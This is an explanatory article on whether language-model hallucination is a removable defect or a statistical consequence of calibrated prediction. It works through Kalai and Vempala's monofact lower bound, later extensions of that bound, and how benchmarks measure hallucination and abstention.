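# Is hallucination a removable defect or a consequence of calibrated prediction?

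## What do hallucination, calibration and abstention mean?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement of fact by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models write fluently on almost any subject, and they give a wrong date or an invented book title in the same assured prose as a correct one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong. When asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates. Some of these errors do damage. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained nonexistent cases.

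### A model as a distribution over text

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens, the words and word fragments into which it divides language. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

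The same language model can predict the next word of someone else's text and write its own, by repeatedly drawing a token from its predictions and adding it to the passage. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model that predicts well can still write falsehoods. Their example is a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard works well if it offers "sandwich" after someone types "tuna", but a program that composes such sentences from scratch will produce mostly falsehoods, because very few of the possible combinations of person, dish, place and day ever happened.

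Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by adjusting the model to give high probability to an enormous collection of text. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false, so the base model learns only what text tends to look like. In post-training, developers train the base model to be an assistant, either with examples of good replies or with a reward for producing them. An assistant can therefore learn habits that are rare in its original text, such as admitting ignorance. Much of the disagreement about hallucination comes from people talking about different stages.

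### False about the world, or false to a document

Suppose a user supplies a document that gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and asks a model for the year stated in the document. The model answers 1998, which is the actual founding year but not the one in the document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source of this example, classes the answer as an intrinsic hallucination, meaning output that contradicts or goes beyond the supplied text.

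Researchers have not agreed on how to classify these errors. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) separates "factuality" hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, from "faithfulness" hallucinations, which depart from the input or the user's instructions. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead distinguish intrinsic hallucination from extrinsic hallucination, which they define as output inconsistent with the training data, and they treat factual error as a separate problem. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 may say at the end of 2024 that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This is false, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. They do count a confident description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. *How Do Uncertainty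 Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the definition of hallucination determines what a benchmark measures.

The dispute over calibration concerns false statements about the world. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must make errors about a supplied document, because if a checker can spot a mismatch by comparing the output with the document, it can discard the output. To simplify the analysis of false statements about the world, they assume a static world and training text that contains only truths. Under those assumptions, the Olympics problem does not arise, and any false statement is also unsupported by the training data.

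### Arbitrary and systematic facts

A stranger's birthday is an arbitrary fact, because it can't be worked out from a rule or from other people's birthdays. Sums are systematic, so a model that has learned to add can get the right total for two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. OpenAI illustrates the difference with pet photographs. Given enough labeled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels are the pets' birthdays, no program, however advanced, will learn to predict them.

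Whether a fact counts as arbitrary depends on whether it follows a pattern. What a person had for lunch is usually arbitrary, but Kalai and Vempala exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model could learn the pattern. They also exclude arithmetic, where mistakes are often called reasoning errors anyway. Some arbitrary facts are still easy to learn. No rule connects Australia with Canberra, but the pairing appears so often in text that a model can memorize it. The difficult facts are both arbitrary and rare, and Kalai and Vempala prove a lower bound on the rate of hallucination for these facts.

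### Two senses of calibration

The idea of calibration comes from forecasting. The statistician Philip Dawid described it in 1982 using the example of a weather forecaster. On days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. A forecaster can meet this standard just by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning, but that doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

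Confidence calibration applies Dawid's test to answers by comparing a model's confidence with how often its answers are correct. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Generative calibration, which Kalai and Vempala define, compares the model with the source of its training text. Write g(y) for the probability that the model generates a statement y, and p(y) for the probability of y in the source. The model is calibrated if, for every value z,

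the average of p(y), over all statements y with g(y) = z, equals z.

Here the "forecast" is the model's probability of making a statement, and the "rain" is that statement appearing in fresh text from the source. The definition applies to pieces of information, however they are worded. A test on single words would be too easy to pass, because trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, were calibrated word by word but mostly wrote gibberish. The condition is weak even for statements, since a model that gives every statement the same probability satisfies it. The formula also has no term for truth, so calibration is connected to truth only by the assumption that the source contains no falsehoods.

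One unknown birthday shows how far apart these two properties are. Suppose a retired dentist was born on March 12. The source gives the date in a town newsletter, but the newsletter is missing from the sample of text on which the model trained. Ignore leap years and treat all dates as equally common. There are 365 candidate statements about the dentist's birthday. Whenever the source gives the date it gives March 12, so p is 1 for that statement and 0 for the other 364. A base model with no information about the dentist spreads its probability evenly, 1/365 on each. The average of p over the 365 statements is (1 + 364 × 0)/365, or 1/365, which is exactly the probability with which the model generates each of them. Its generative calibration is perfect, and the date it produces is wrong 99.7% of the time. (Real birthdays cluster somewhat by season. A model that samples dates in proportion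 to their frequency is calibrated in the same way, on average over many such people.)

Another assistant, asked the same question, assigns 1/365 confidence to any date it could name, so it replies that it doesn't know. Its confidence calibration is also perfect, because over many such questions about one date in 365 would be correct. It has stated nothing false, but it lacks generative calibration, at least if the source seldom answers such questions with "I don't know", because it puts nearly all its probability on a reply that the source hardly ever contains.

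A model can also have both properties, by sampling a date and adding that it is almost certainly wrong, or neither, by always answering July 3 and claiming 90% confidence. Neither kind of calibration implies the other, and a model with either or both can still give a wrong date.

Writers often don't say which kind of calibration they mean, so their claims seem to conflict. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a post-trained model should be poorly calibrated, by which they mean a weak form of generative calibration. OpenAI, describing the same line of research for a general audience, means confidence calibration when it treats calibration as desirable and remarks that it takes much less computation than accuracy. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so. Kalai and Vempala reprint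 a chart in which post-training worsens the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4, but they caution that the chart concerns a multiple-choice test and not the generative property in their theorem. The review *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* cites Kalai and Vempala for the claim that hallucinations are a consequence of calibrated models, but explains "calibrated" as confidence that matches the probability of being true. Under that definition, the theorem would mean that accurate confidence causes falsehoods, which Kalai and Vempala do not assert.

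### Abstention and its two errors

Abstention means declining to answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats it as a spectrum that includes partial cases, such as "I don't know" followed by a guess. Benchmarks differ on what counts as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts any reply that expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. Bang and colleagues do not count an attempt to correct the question as a refusal because, they say, all the questions in their short-answer test are valid.

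False commitment is answering a question on which the model should have abstained, and false abstention is declining a question it could have answered correctly. Naming any date for the dentist is a false commitment, even the one time in 365 that the date is right, so a false commitment is not always a false statement. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses "hallucination rate" for false commitment. One of its tests poses 100 questions without the evidence needed to answer them, and counts every answer as a hallucination. In its main experiment, an instruction to abstain reduced the rate to zero for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but also led to false abstention on 10% of answerable items.

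False abstention is hard to measure because it depends on what the model would have said if it had answered. Bang and colleagues approximate it by drawing questions from Wikipedia, assuming that every model trained on it, and counting every refusal as false. By that measure, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falsely refused 83% of the questions. But some of those refusals were probably justified, because a small model may never have retained many of the facts, and 48% of the answers it did give were wrong.

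### What a hallucination rate divides by

Suppose a model answers 40 questions correctly on a 100-question test, answers 30 incorrectly and abstains on the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 30% if the denominator is all 100 questions, but about 43% if the denominator is only the 70 it answered.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30 / 100 | 30% |
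| questions attempted | 30 / 70 | 43% |
| questions not answered correctly | 30 / 60 | 50% |

Studies divide the number of false answers by different totals. Kalai and colleagues divide by all questions, which gives the chance that a question produces a false answer. Bang and colleagues divide by the questions attempted, which measures how far to trust an answer the model gives. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, divides by the questions not answered correctly, including any answered only in part. This estimates how often a model makes something up when it lacks the right answer.

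That last denominator can mislead a casual reader. A model that gets 99 questions right and the hundredth wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. In the results of Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Since the 81% applies only to the 61% of questions it did not answer correctly, wrong answers made up about 49% of the total. Artificial Analysis has kept this denominator in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, where the lowest hallucination rate in autumn 2026 was 4%.

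The choice of denominator also changes how far apart two models appear. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each gave an acceptable description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more. The rates are about 44% and 60% of attempted questions, and 49% and 96% of questions not answered correctly. The gap ranges from 17 to 47 points, although the two models know about the same amount. A hallucination rate should therefore be reported with accuracy and the abstention rate. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, instead uses the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The invented model above would score 47% on this measure.

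### The two positions

On one view, hallucination is a consequence of calibrated prediction, because a base model that matches the statistics of its source must assign some probability to plausible falsehoods about rare, arbitrary facts. On the other, it is a removable defect, because a finished assistant need not reproduce the statistics of its training text, and developers can train it to abstain or can correct the information it has stored. These views conflict less than they seem to. Kalai and Vempala, who proved a lower bound on hallucination in calibrated base models, write that it should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

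## Why must a calibrated text generator state some falsehoods?

Suppose one in five facts in tomorrow's local news posts has not appeared in any earlier post. If a base model matches the statistics of those posts, about a fifth of its output must be statements absent from its training text. It can't copy the new facts from that text, and plausible falsehoods far outnumber them, so almost all of these statements will be false.

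Kalai and Vempala turned this reasoning into a theorem, which they presented in 2024 at the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing. It applies to any procedure that takes in text and produces a text generator, regardless of its architecture or how much computation it uses.

### An idealized world

A lower bound is more convincing if it holds under good conditions, so Kalai and Vempala make the conditions nearly ideal. Besides the unchanging world and error-free training text already mentioned, they assume that the training data consist of n documents drawn independently from the source, and that each document states at most one fact. The trained model then writes documents from scratch, with no prompt. (OpenAI later published an extension to prompts.)

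Their main example is a post about who ate what, where and when. Suppose that a city has 1,000 dishes and 1,000 restaurants, and that everyone eats one lunch a day. There are then a million possible statements about what a given person ate for lunch on a given day and where, and 999,999 of them are false. The theorem requires that, as in this example, falsehoods greatly outnumber facts among the plausible statements of the type in question.

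The argument also needs a condition that Kalai and Vempala call regularity. Given the training data, all statements absent from the data must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. Statements about people's lunches nearly meet this condition if people choose their lunches at random, but a post about someone's Tuesday lunch rules out every other lunch for that person on that day. Kalai and Vempala therefore also prove a version in which the most likely unseen statement can be up to r times as likely as the average one.

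Statements can be "equally likely to be true" only if the truth is uncertain, so the theorem treats the world itself as random. Chance determines which statements are true and how often the source makes each one, and the source then produces the training data. This randomness matters because a perfect copy of the source would be perfectly calibrated and would never state a falsehood. Such a model can exist under the theorem, but no training procedure can reliably find one from the data.

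### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is absent from the training data. Calculating it requires knowing the source, but it can be estimated from the sample alone by dividing the number of items that appear exactly once by the size of the sample. This method goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, lists ecology and language modeling among its later uses.

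In a sample of ten posts about lunch, four report that the mayor had soup at the harbor café on Monday, three report the same wedding lunch on Saturday, and the other three each report a lunch that no other post mentions. Three facts appear exactly once, so the monofact rate is 3/10, and the estimated chance that the next post reports a new lunch is 30%. The denominator is the number of posts (10), not the number of different facts (5).

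If you set aside one of the ten posts and read the other nine, the post you set aside contains a fact that is new to you only if that fact appears nowhere else. This is true of three of the ten posts. The monofact rate is therefore the share of posts whose facts would be new to a reader of all the others. Because every post is a random draw from the source, this share is also a good estimate of the probability that the next post will contain a new fact. On average, it exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n.

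For a million documents, the estimate is within about 0.7 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability, whatever the source, but for ten documents the same formula guarantees nothing. The guarantee limits only the absolute error. If the true missing mass is one in a million, an error of half a percentage point is 5,000 times as large, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can be accurate in this relative sense for every possible source. Kalai and Vempala need only the absolute guarantee, because their bound subtracts the error.

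### Miscalibration as a distance

Real models are at best roughly calibrated, so the theorem needs a measure of how far a model falls short. Kalai and Vempala group statements that the model generates with equal probability. Within each group, they replace each statement's probability in the source with the group's average. Miscalibration is half the sum, over all statements, of the absolute difference between the model's probability and this average.

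Here is a case with four statements.

| Statement | Model | Source | Source, averaged by group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The differences add up to 0.4, and the miscalibration is half that, 0.2. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of statements. For example, the model produces A or B 60% of the time, and the averaged source does so 80% of the time. For large collections of statements, Kalai and Vempala also allow grouping statements with roughly equal probabilities, and the theorem holds for any number of groups.

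### The bound

With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The number s measures how rare facts are, with at most e^(−s) facts for every falsehood. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01. The second-to-last term is then 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, and the last is 7/√n, rounded up.

Suppose a model trains on a million lunch posts, and 200,000 of them report a lunch that appears nowhere else. The monofact rate is then 20%. We can calculate the bound from this rate, assuming a million falsehoods for every fact.

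| Term | What it allows for | No miscalibration | Miscalibration of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monofact rate | facts missing from the training data | 20% | 20% |
| Miscalibration | departures from the source's statistics | 0 | −15 |
| 300 × facts/falsehoods | unseen statements that happen to be true | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 7/√n | error in the Good–Turing estimate | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| **Lowest possible hallucination rate** | | **19.3%** | **4.3%** |

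If the miscalibration is above 0.193, the bound falls below zero and gives no information, so a model that badly calibrated might hallucinate rarely or constantly. Under the theorem, a model could hallucinate less by giving up calibration, but poor calibration doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations.

The bound also weakens when there are fewer falsehoods per fact. With 1,000 falsehoods per fact, the third term rises to 30 points, which is more than the whole monofact rate. For birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones, the term is 82 points, so at 99% confidence this theorem gives no useful result for the dentist in the previous section. At 90% confidence, the term shrinks to about 8 points. The extension to prompts suits such questions better.

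Monofact rates differ between kinds of facts, and Kalai and Vempala show that the bound applies to each kind separately. They suggest that half of all lunch posts might report something that appears only once in the training data, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half the lunches it describes. The same model's minimum hallucination rate for the titles of published articles could be close to zero.

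### Why the bound holds

In their proof, Kalai and Vempala reverse the order of events. They fix the training data and the model first, then draw the truth at random from all the worlds that could have produced those data. This gives the same probabilities and makes it obvious that the model can't depend on facts it hasn't seen.

Write U for the set of unseen statements, F for the facts and H for the falsehoods. The training data contain no errors, so every falsehood is an unseen statement. The hallucination rate is therefore the probability that the model gives to unseen statements, minus the part of it that lands on unseen truths:

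g(H) = g(U) − g(F ∩ U)

Calibration keeps g(U), the total probability the model gives unseen statements, large. The source gives these statements a total probability of p(U), the missing mass. A perfectly calibrated model gives every statement the average probability of its group, which can shift some probability from unseen truths to seen statements in the same group. This loss is small on average because seen statements are so few and regularity prevents any unseen statement from being unusually common. An imperfectly calibrated model can reduce g(U) further, but by no more than the amount of its miscalibration.

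Regularity keeps g(F ∩ U), the probability that the model generates an unseen fact, small. Under regularity, every unseen statement has the same tiny chance of being true, no greater than the ratio of facts to falsehoods. The model is fixed before chance determines which of these statements are true, so it doesn't matter which ones it favors.

So, on average, the hallucination rate can't be much below the missing mass minus the miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala then use the Good–Turing estimate to replace the unknown missing mass with the monofact rate. To turn the average into a 99% guarantee, they use Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds 100 times its average at most 1% of the time. Most of the factor of 300 in the bound comes from this step. The bound on birthdays is so poor because Markov's inequality is loose.

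### A calibrated model that hallucinates no more than this

No proof could show that calibrated models must hallucinate far more often than the monofact rate, because Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that doesn't. The model memorizes the training data and calculates the monofact rate. In the example above, it would write a randomly chosen statement from its training data 80% of the time and a randomly chosen unseen statement the other 20%.

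This model hallucinates at most 20% of the time, since all its falsehoods are among the unseen statements. It is also almost perfectly calibrated. Its seen statements form one group and its unseen statements another, so its miscalibration is at most the difference between the monofact rate and the missing mass. For a million documents, this difference is at most about 0.7 percentage points with 99% probability. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the model is inefficient and would be a poor language model.

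Other calibrated models hallucinate much more often. In the city of a million possible lunches, a model that gives every statement the same probability would write almost nothing but falsehoods. The monofact rate is roughly the lowest hallucination rate a calibrated model can have, and the theorem is no reason to expect a particular model to achieve it.

### What the theorem leaves out

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once in its training data. This finding applies to invented references, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Researchers want people to find their articles, so even an uncited article usually appears on its author's CV, on a university web page and in several indexes. The monofact rate for references should therefore be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may instead be limited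 capacity, since a model has to store much besides titles. If so, a better architecture or a database of references could fix the problem without reducing calibration.

Even a training set as large as the web probably contains many facts that appear only once, because developers work to remove duplicates and the web is full of unremarkable material such as the minutes of public meetings. In many collections where a few items are common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once also stays about the same as the collection grows.

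The theorem also does not cover systematic facts, such as arithmetic. A correct sum that nobody has written down and an invented book title are equally new, but only the sum is safe to state. Kalai and Vempala think that models may be able to represent this difference, and that this could help reduce hallucinations.

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, because a model doesn't have to be calibrated. In their example, a model that writes only the word "yay" never hallucinates, but it is useless. A less extreme model writes "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the other 1%, so it hallucinates less than 1% of the time. On the measure used in pretraining, this mixed model does worse than the ordinary one by less than seven bits per document, which is little for a long document. A model can therefore score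 well in pretraining and still rarely hallucinate. The theorem assumes calibration, and Kalai and Vempala argue that pretraining produces it but don't prove this.

Kalai and Vempala also concede that either of two features of real text, which their idealized version leaves out, could lower the minimum hallucination rate. Documents usually contain several facts, and facts overlap. For example, if someone had a tuna sandwich at a restaurant last Tuesday, then that person has eaten at the restaurant.

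### Giving up calibration is not enough

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under nearly the same assumptions, even an uncalibrated model can't avoid hallucinating unless it makes only statements from its training data. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside that data, that is, if g(U) > 0. A model that innovates almost certainly gives some probability to falsehoods.

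To prove this, suppose that at most K statements are true in any possible world, and let |U| be the number of unseen statements. By regularity, every unseen statement has the same chance q of being true, so the expected number of unseen truths is q × |U|. This can't be more than K, so q is at most K/|U|. Any given unseen statement that the model might produce is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, and if it is false, the model sometimes hallucinates. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, the chance that the model never hallucinates is at most one in a million.

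Conversely, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because every falsehood is an unseen statement. A perfectly calibrated model innovates whenever the missing mass is above zero, so Kalai and Vempala's conclusion that such a model must sometimes hallucinate is a special case.

For practical purposes, though, "sometimes" is a weak conclusion. Most language models give at least a minute probability to every possible string, as Kalai and Vempala point out, so they all hallucinate with some probability and no theorem is needed to show it. What matters is how often, and Das and Srivastava have a bound for this as well. With probability at least 1 − δ,

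g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

With the same million facts and trillion unseen statements, and at 99% confidence, the factor in parentheses is 0.9999. If 20% of a model's output is unseen statements, at least 19.998% of its output is false. If the share is 0.1%, the minimum is just under 0.1%. The formula has no term for miscalibration, so post-training that makes a model less calibrated reduces these hallucinations only if it also makes the model produce fewer unseen statements.

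Das and Srivastava give another lower bound on the hallucination rate, g(U)/(K + 1), which holds with even greater confidence, 1 − K/|U|. If the model gives no unseen statement more than 1/(K + 1) of g(U), then the truths, of which there are at most K, leave at least 1/(K + 1) of g(U) for falsehoods. If the model instead puts more than 1/(K + 1) of g(U) on a single statement, that statement is almost certainly false, and it alone puts the hallucination rate above the bound. Although the bound is almost certain to hold, it is very low. With a million facts, it is about a millionth of g(U).

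Das and Srivastava's bounds also hold however large the training set is. Regularity has two parts, equal chances of being true and equal expected frequencies, and they assume only the first. When Kalai and Vempala drop the assumption about frequencies, the falsehood term in their bound grows in proportion to n, the number of training documents, so with enough documents the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination. That left open the possibility that a large enough training set would remove hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't depend on n, so a model that continues to produce unseen statements continues to hallucinate. More data can still help a calibrated model by reducing the missing mass, and therefore the share of its output that has to be new. But expressing Das and Srivastava's result in terms of missing mass requires dividing by K + 1. With a million facts and a missing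 mass of 20%, a calibrated model's guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is then only about one in five million.

The only complete escape is g(U) = 0, meaning the model never goes beyond its training statements. In Kalai and Vempala's version of the framework, a document that makes no factual claim counts as an "empty fact", which always belongs to the seen statements. A model can therefore escape by repeating training statements or by making no factual claim. Das and Srivastava suggest treating a database that the model queries as an extension of the training data. This enlarges the set of safe statements, but the model can still generate statements found in neither the training data nor the database.

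### Can patterns reveal unseen truths?

All these results assume that a model can't tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. Mild patterns in the facts weaken the results only slightly, but the argument fails once some unseen statements have a substantial chance of being true. If the most likely unseen statement is ten times as likely to be true as the average one, Kalai and Vempala's falsehood term is ten times as large, or 0.3 points instead of 0.03 in the lunch example. If it is 1,000 times as likely, the term is 30 points and the bound no longer implies that the model must state any falsehoods.

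Das and Srivastava tested a case in which patterns exist. They trained n-gram models, which choose each word from the few before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews, and asked human and AI judges whether each new text could be a review. The share of output that was new closely tracked the share that the judges rejected. But a text can read like a review and still be false, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models can pick out unseen truths.

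Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give a better test. They point out that if the assumption held everywhere, no learning procedure could make discoveries, since a discovery is a true statement absent from the training data. They trained models on the November 2024 version of a materials database and tested them on materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Given the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure that didn't reveal the composition, the models had to produce the exact formula.

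OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b produced the right formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of the materials when no set of elements appeared exactly once in its training data, and for 27.8% when every set appeared exactly once. Without the description of the structure, the rates were 13.9% and 20.6%, respectively. If three elements can each have a subscript from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 combinations, and 16 random guesses would succeed less than 2% of the time. In this field, at least, models can distinguish some unseen truths from unseen falsehoods.

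Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide the unseen statements into a large arbitrary region, where Kalai and Vempala's assumption holds, and a smaller "frontier" of promising candidates. If each candidate on the frontier has a 10% chance of being true, a model that draws on it produces nine falsehoods for every discovery on average. At 50%, it produces one falsehood per discovery. Higher probabilities make hallucination less frequent but don't eliminate it. For example, if a model devotes 20% of its output to unseen statements, and none of them has more than a 30% chance of being true, then on average at least 14% of its output is false. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment, a higher monofact rate led to both more discoveries and more hallucinations on unseen materials from the 2024 database. They acknowledge that the probabilities on the frontier are hard to estimate, so nobody can yet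 say how much lower the minimum hallucination rate is for a given kind of fact.

Patterns can also help with facts about people. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, gave five models the home cities of fictitious people, but the languages of only a fifth of them. The models then ranked ten possible languages for each remaining person. Three of the models ranked the right language first every time, and the other two nearly always did. If Raul lives in Paris, "Raul speaks French" is far more likely to be true than "Raul speaks Japanese", even though the model has seen neither statement.

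The same kind of inference can produce falsehoods. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invented link between the country people live in and the programming language they use. Google's Gemma-2-9B ranked the answer that fit the link an average of 0.19 places from the top. Another model, Qwen-2-7B, averaged 3.63, not much better than the 4.5 expected from chance. The link held for every training example, so the inference was reasonable on that evidence alone. It counts as a hallucination because where people live doesn't determine which programming language they use.

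## Does the argument survive questions that allow "I don't know"?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem describes a model that writes unprompted. Most people use language models by asking them questions, and a model can reply that it doesn't know. In a September 2025 preprint released by OpenAI, Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extend the theory to this case. *Nature* published a later version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

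In the extended theory, each question (or prompt) has a set of plausible replies, some valid and the rest errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Ignoring leap years, a question that asks for someone's birthday as a day and month has 366 plausible replies. Two are valid, the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 are wrong dates.

The source of the training text responds to every question with either a correct answer or "I don't know." The model trains on a sample of these exchanges and then answers questions drawn in the same way. The four researchers concede that real users' questions differ from those in the training text, but expect this mismatch to cause more errors.

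### Using a text generator as a classifier

The proof compares answering a question with the easier task of labeling question-and-reply pairs as valid or invalid. Half the pairs come from the source, so they are valid. In the other half, each question comes with a wrong reply picked at random.

Any language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every reply a probability. We label a reply valid if its probability is above a threshold, and invalid otherwise. OpenAI's researchers set the threshold at 1/K, where K is the smallest number of wrong replies to any question. For birthdays, the threshold is 1/364.

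A well-trained model gives "Greetings. How can I help?" much more probability than "Greatings. How kan eye help?", so it can label both correctly and rarely writes the second. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a stranger's birthday doesn't, so a model that has never seen the birthday will do badly both at judging whether a given date is correct and at producing the right one.

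### The theorem

For any error-free source and any model,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − k/K − δ.

The misclassification rate is the share of test pairs that the model labels wrongly, and k is the largest number of valid replies that any question has. For birthdays, k/K is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's replies to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold and the share of the source's replies to which the model does so.

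Suppose the source answers every birthday question, and a model has learned the dates for 80% of the questions people ask. For the other 20%, it picks one of the 365 dates at random. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model labels all of them invalid, including the true one. It therefore mislabels 20% of the valid pairs and none of the invalid pairs, so its misclassification rate is 10%, and twice that is 20%. Since 80% of the model's replies and 80% of the source's are above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is 19.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right.

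This theorem holds for every source and every model, whereas the earlier one held with high probability in a world where chance had determined the facts. Chance now matters only for working out how high the misclassification rate must be. The bound is informative only when every question has many wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer and, counting "I don't know", two valid ones, so k/K is 2 and the bound is useless. Because K is a minimum over all questions, a few yes-or-no questions can also make the bound useless for a large mixed set. It is more informative for one kind of question at a time, provided δ is small for that kind.

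### Above and below the threshold

The proof deals separately with the two kinds of mistakes the classifier can make.

The classifier labels a wrong reply valid when the model gives that reply a probability above 1/K. Wrong replies make up half the test, and each question has at least K of them, so any one wrong reply accounts for at most 1/(2K) of the test pairs for its question. Since the model produces each mislabeled reply more than 1/K of the time, that reply adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

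The classifier also labels a valid reply invalid when the model gives it a probability of 1/K or less. Let b be the share of the source's replies that it mislabels this way. Valid pairs are half the test, so these mistakes add b/2 to the misclassification rate. By the definition of δ, at least b − δ of the model's replies must also have probabilities of 1/K or less. Of these, valid replies make up at most k/K, because a question has at most k valid replies and each one here has a probability of at most 1/K. The rest, at least b − δ − k/K, are errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

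So a calibrated model has to produce low-probability replies as often as the source does, and almost all the low-probability replies it can produce are wrong.

### Why pretraining should keep δ small

A small δ is an even weaker requirement than calibration in the original theorem. Without prompts, δ can't exceed miscalibration as Kalai and Vempala measured it, because they took the largest gap over all sets of statements and δ is the gap for one set. It is also easy to estimate δ by drawing some replies from the training text and some from the model, then comparing the shares above the threshold.

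Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability) that the model assigns to text from the source. To see how this affects δ, take a trained model and multiply the probability of every reply above the threshold by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Write m for the share of the model's replies above the threshold and q for the source's share. For a single question, the loss becomes

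L(s) = L(1) − q ln s + ln(sm + 1 − m).

At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this curve is m − q. The size of the slope is δ, even when we average over many questions. If 90% of the model's replies but only 80% of the source's are above the threshold, the slope is 0.1, and a slightly smaller s would reduce the loss. If training has reached a point where no such adjustment helps, δ must be zero.

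This doesn't prove that real training reaches that point. The loss in the formula is the loss on fresh text, and a model that has memorized its training examples can have a low loss on those and still be overconfident about new ones. Fixing the problem may also lower the loss only slightly. In the example, even the best choice of s would lower it by only about 0.06 bits per reply.

More general results support the connection between loss and calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) shows that, for predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, the calibration error has upper and lower limits set by how much a smooth adjustment of the predictions could reduce the loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a language model is calibrated over a set of answer categories exactly when no adjustment from a matching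 family would reduce its loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues still have to assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, which they expect only when the adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make a whole category of answers less likely, it must estimate before the first token how likely its answer is to fall in that category. That estimate should be easier to make for a one-word answer than for the result of a long calculation.

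Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea on models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step were not, and neither were post-trained models. However, the study measured confidence calibration, defining a model's confidence as the share of its repeated answers that had the same meaning. The results therefore make the argument about training more credible, but they are not measurements of δ.

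### Rare answers and the singleton rate

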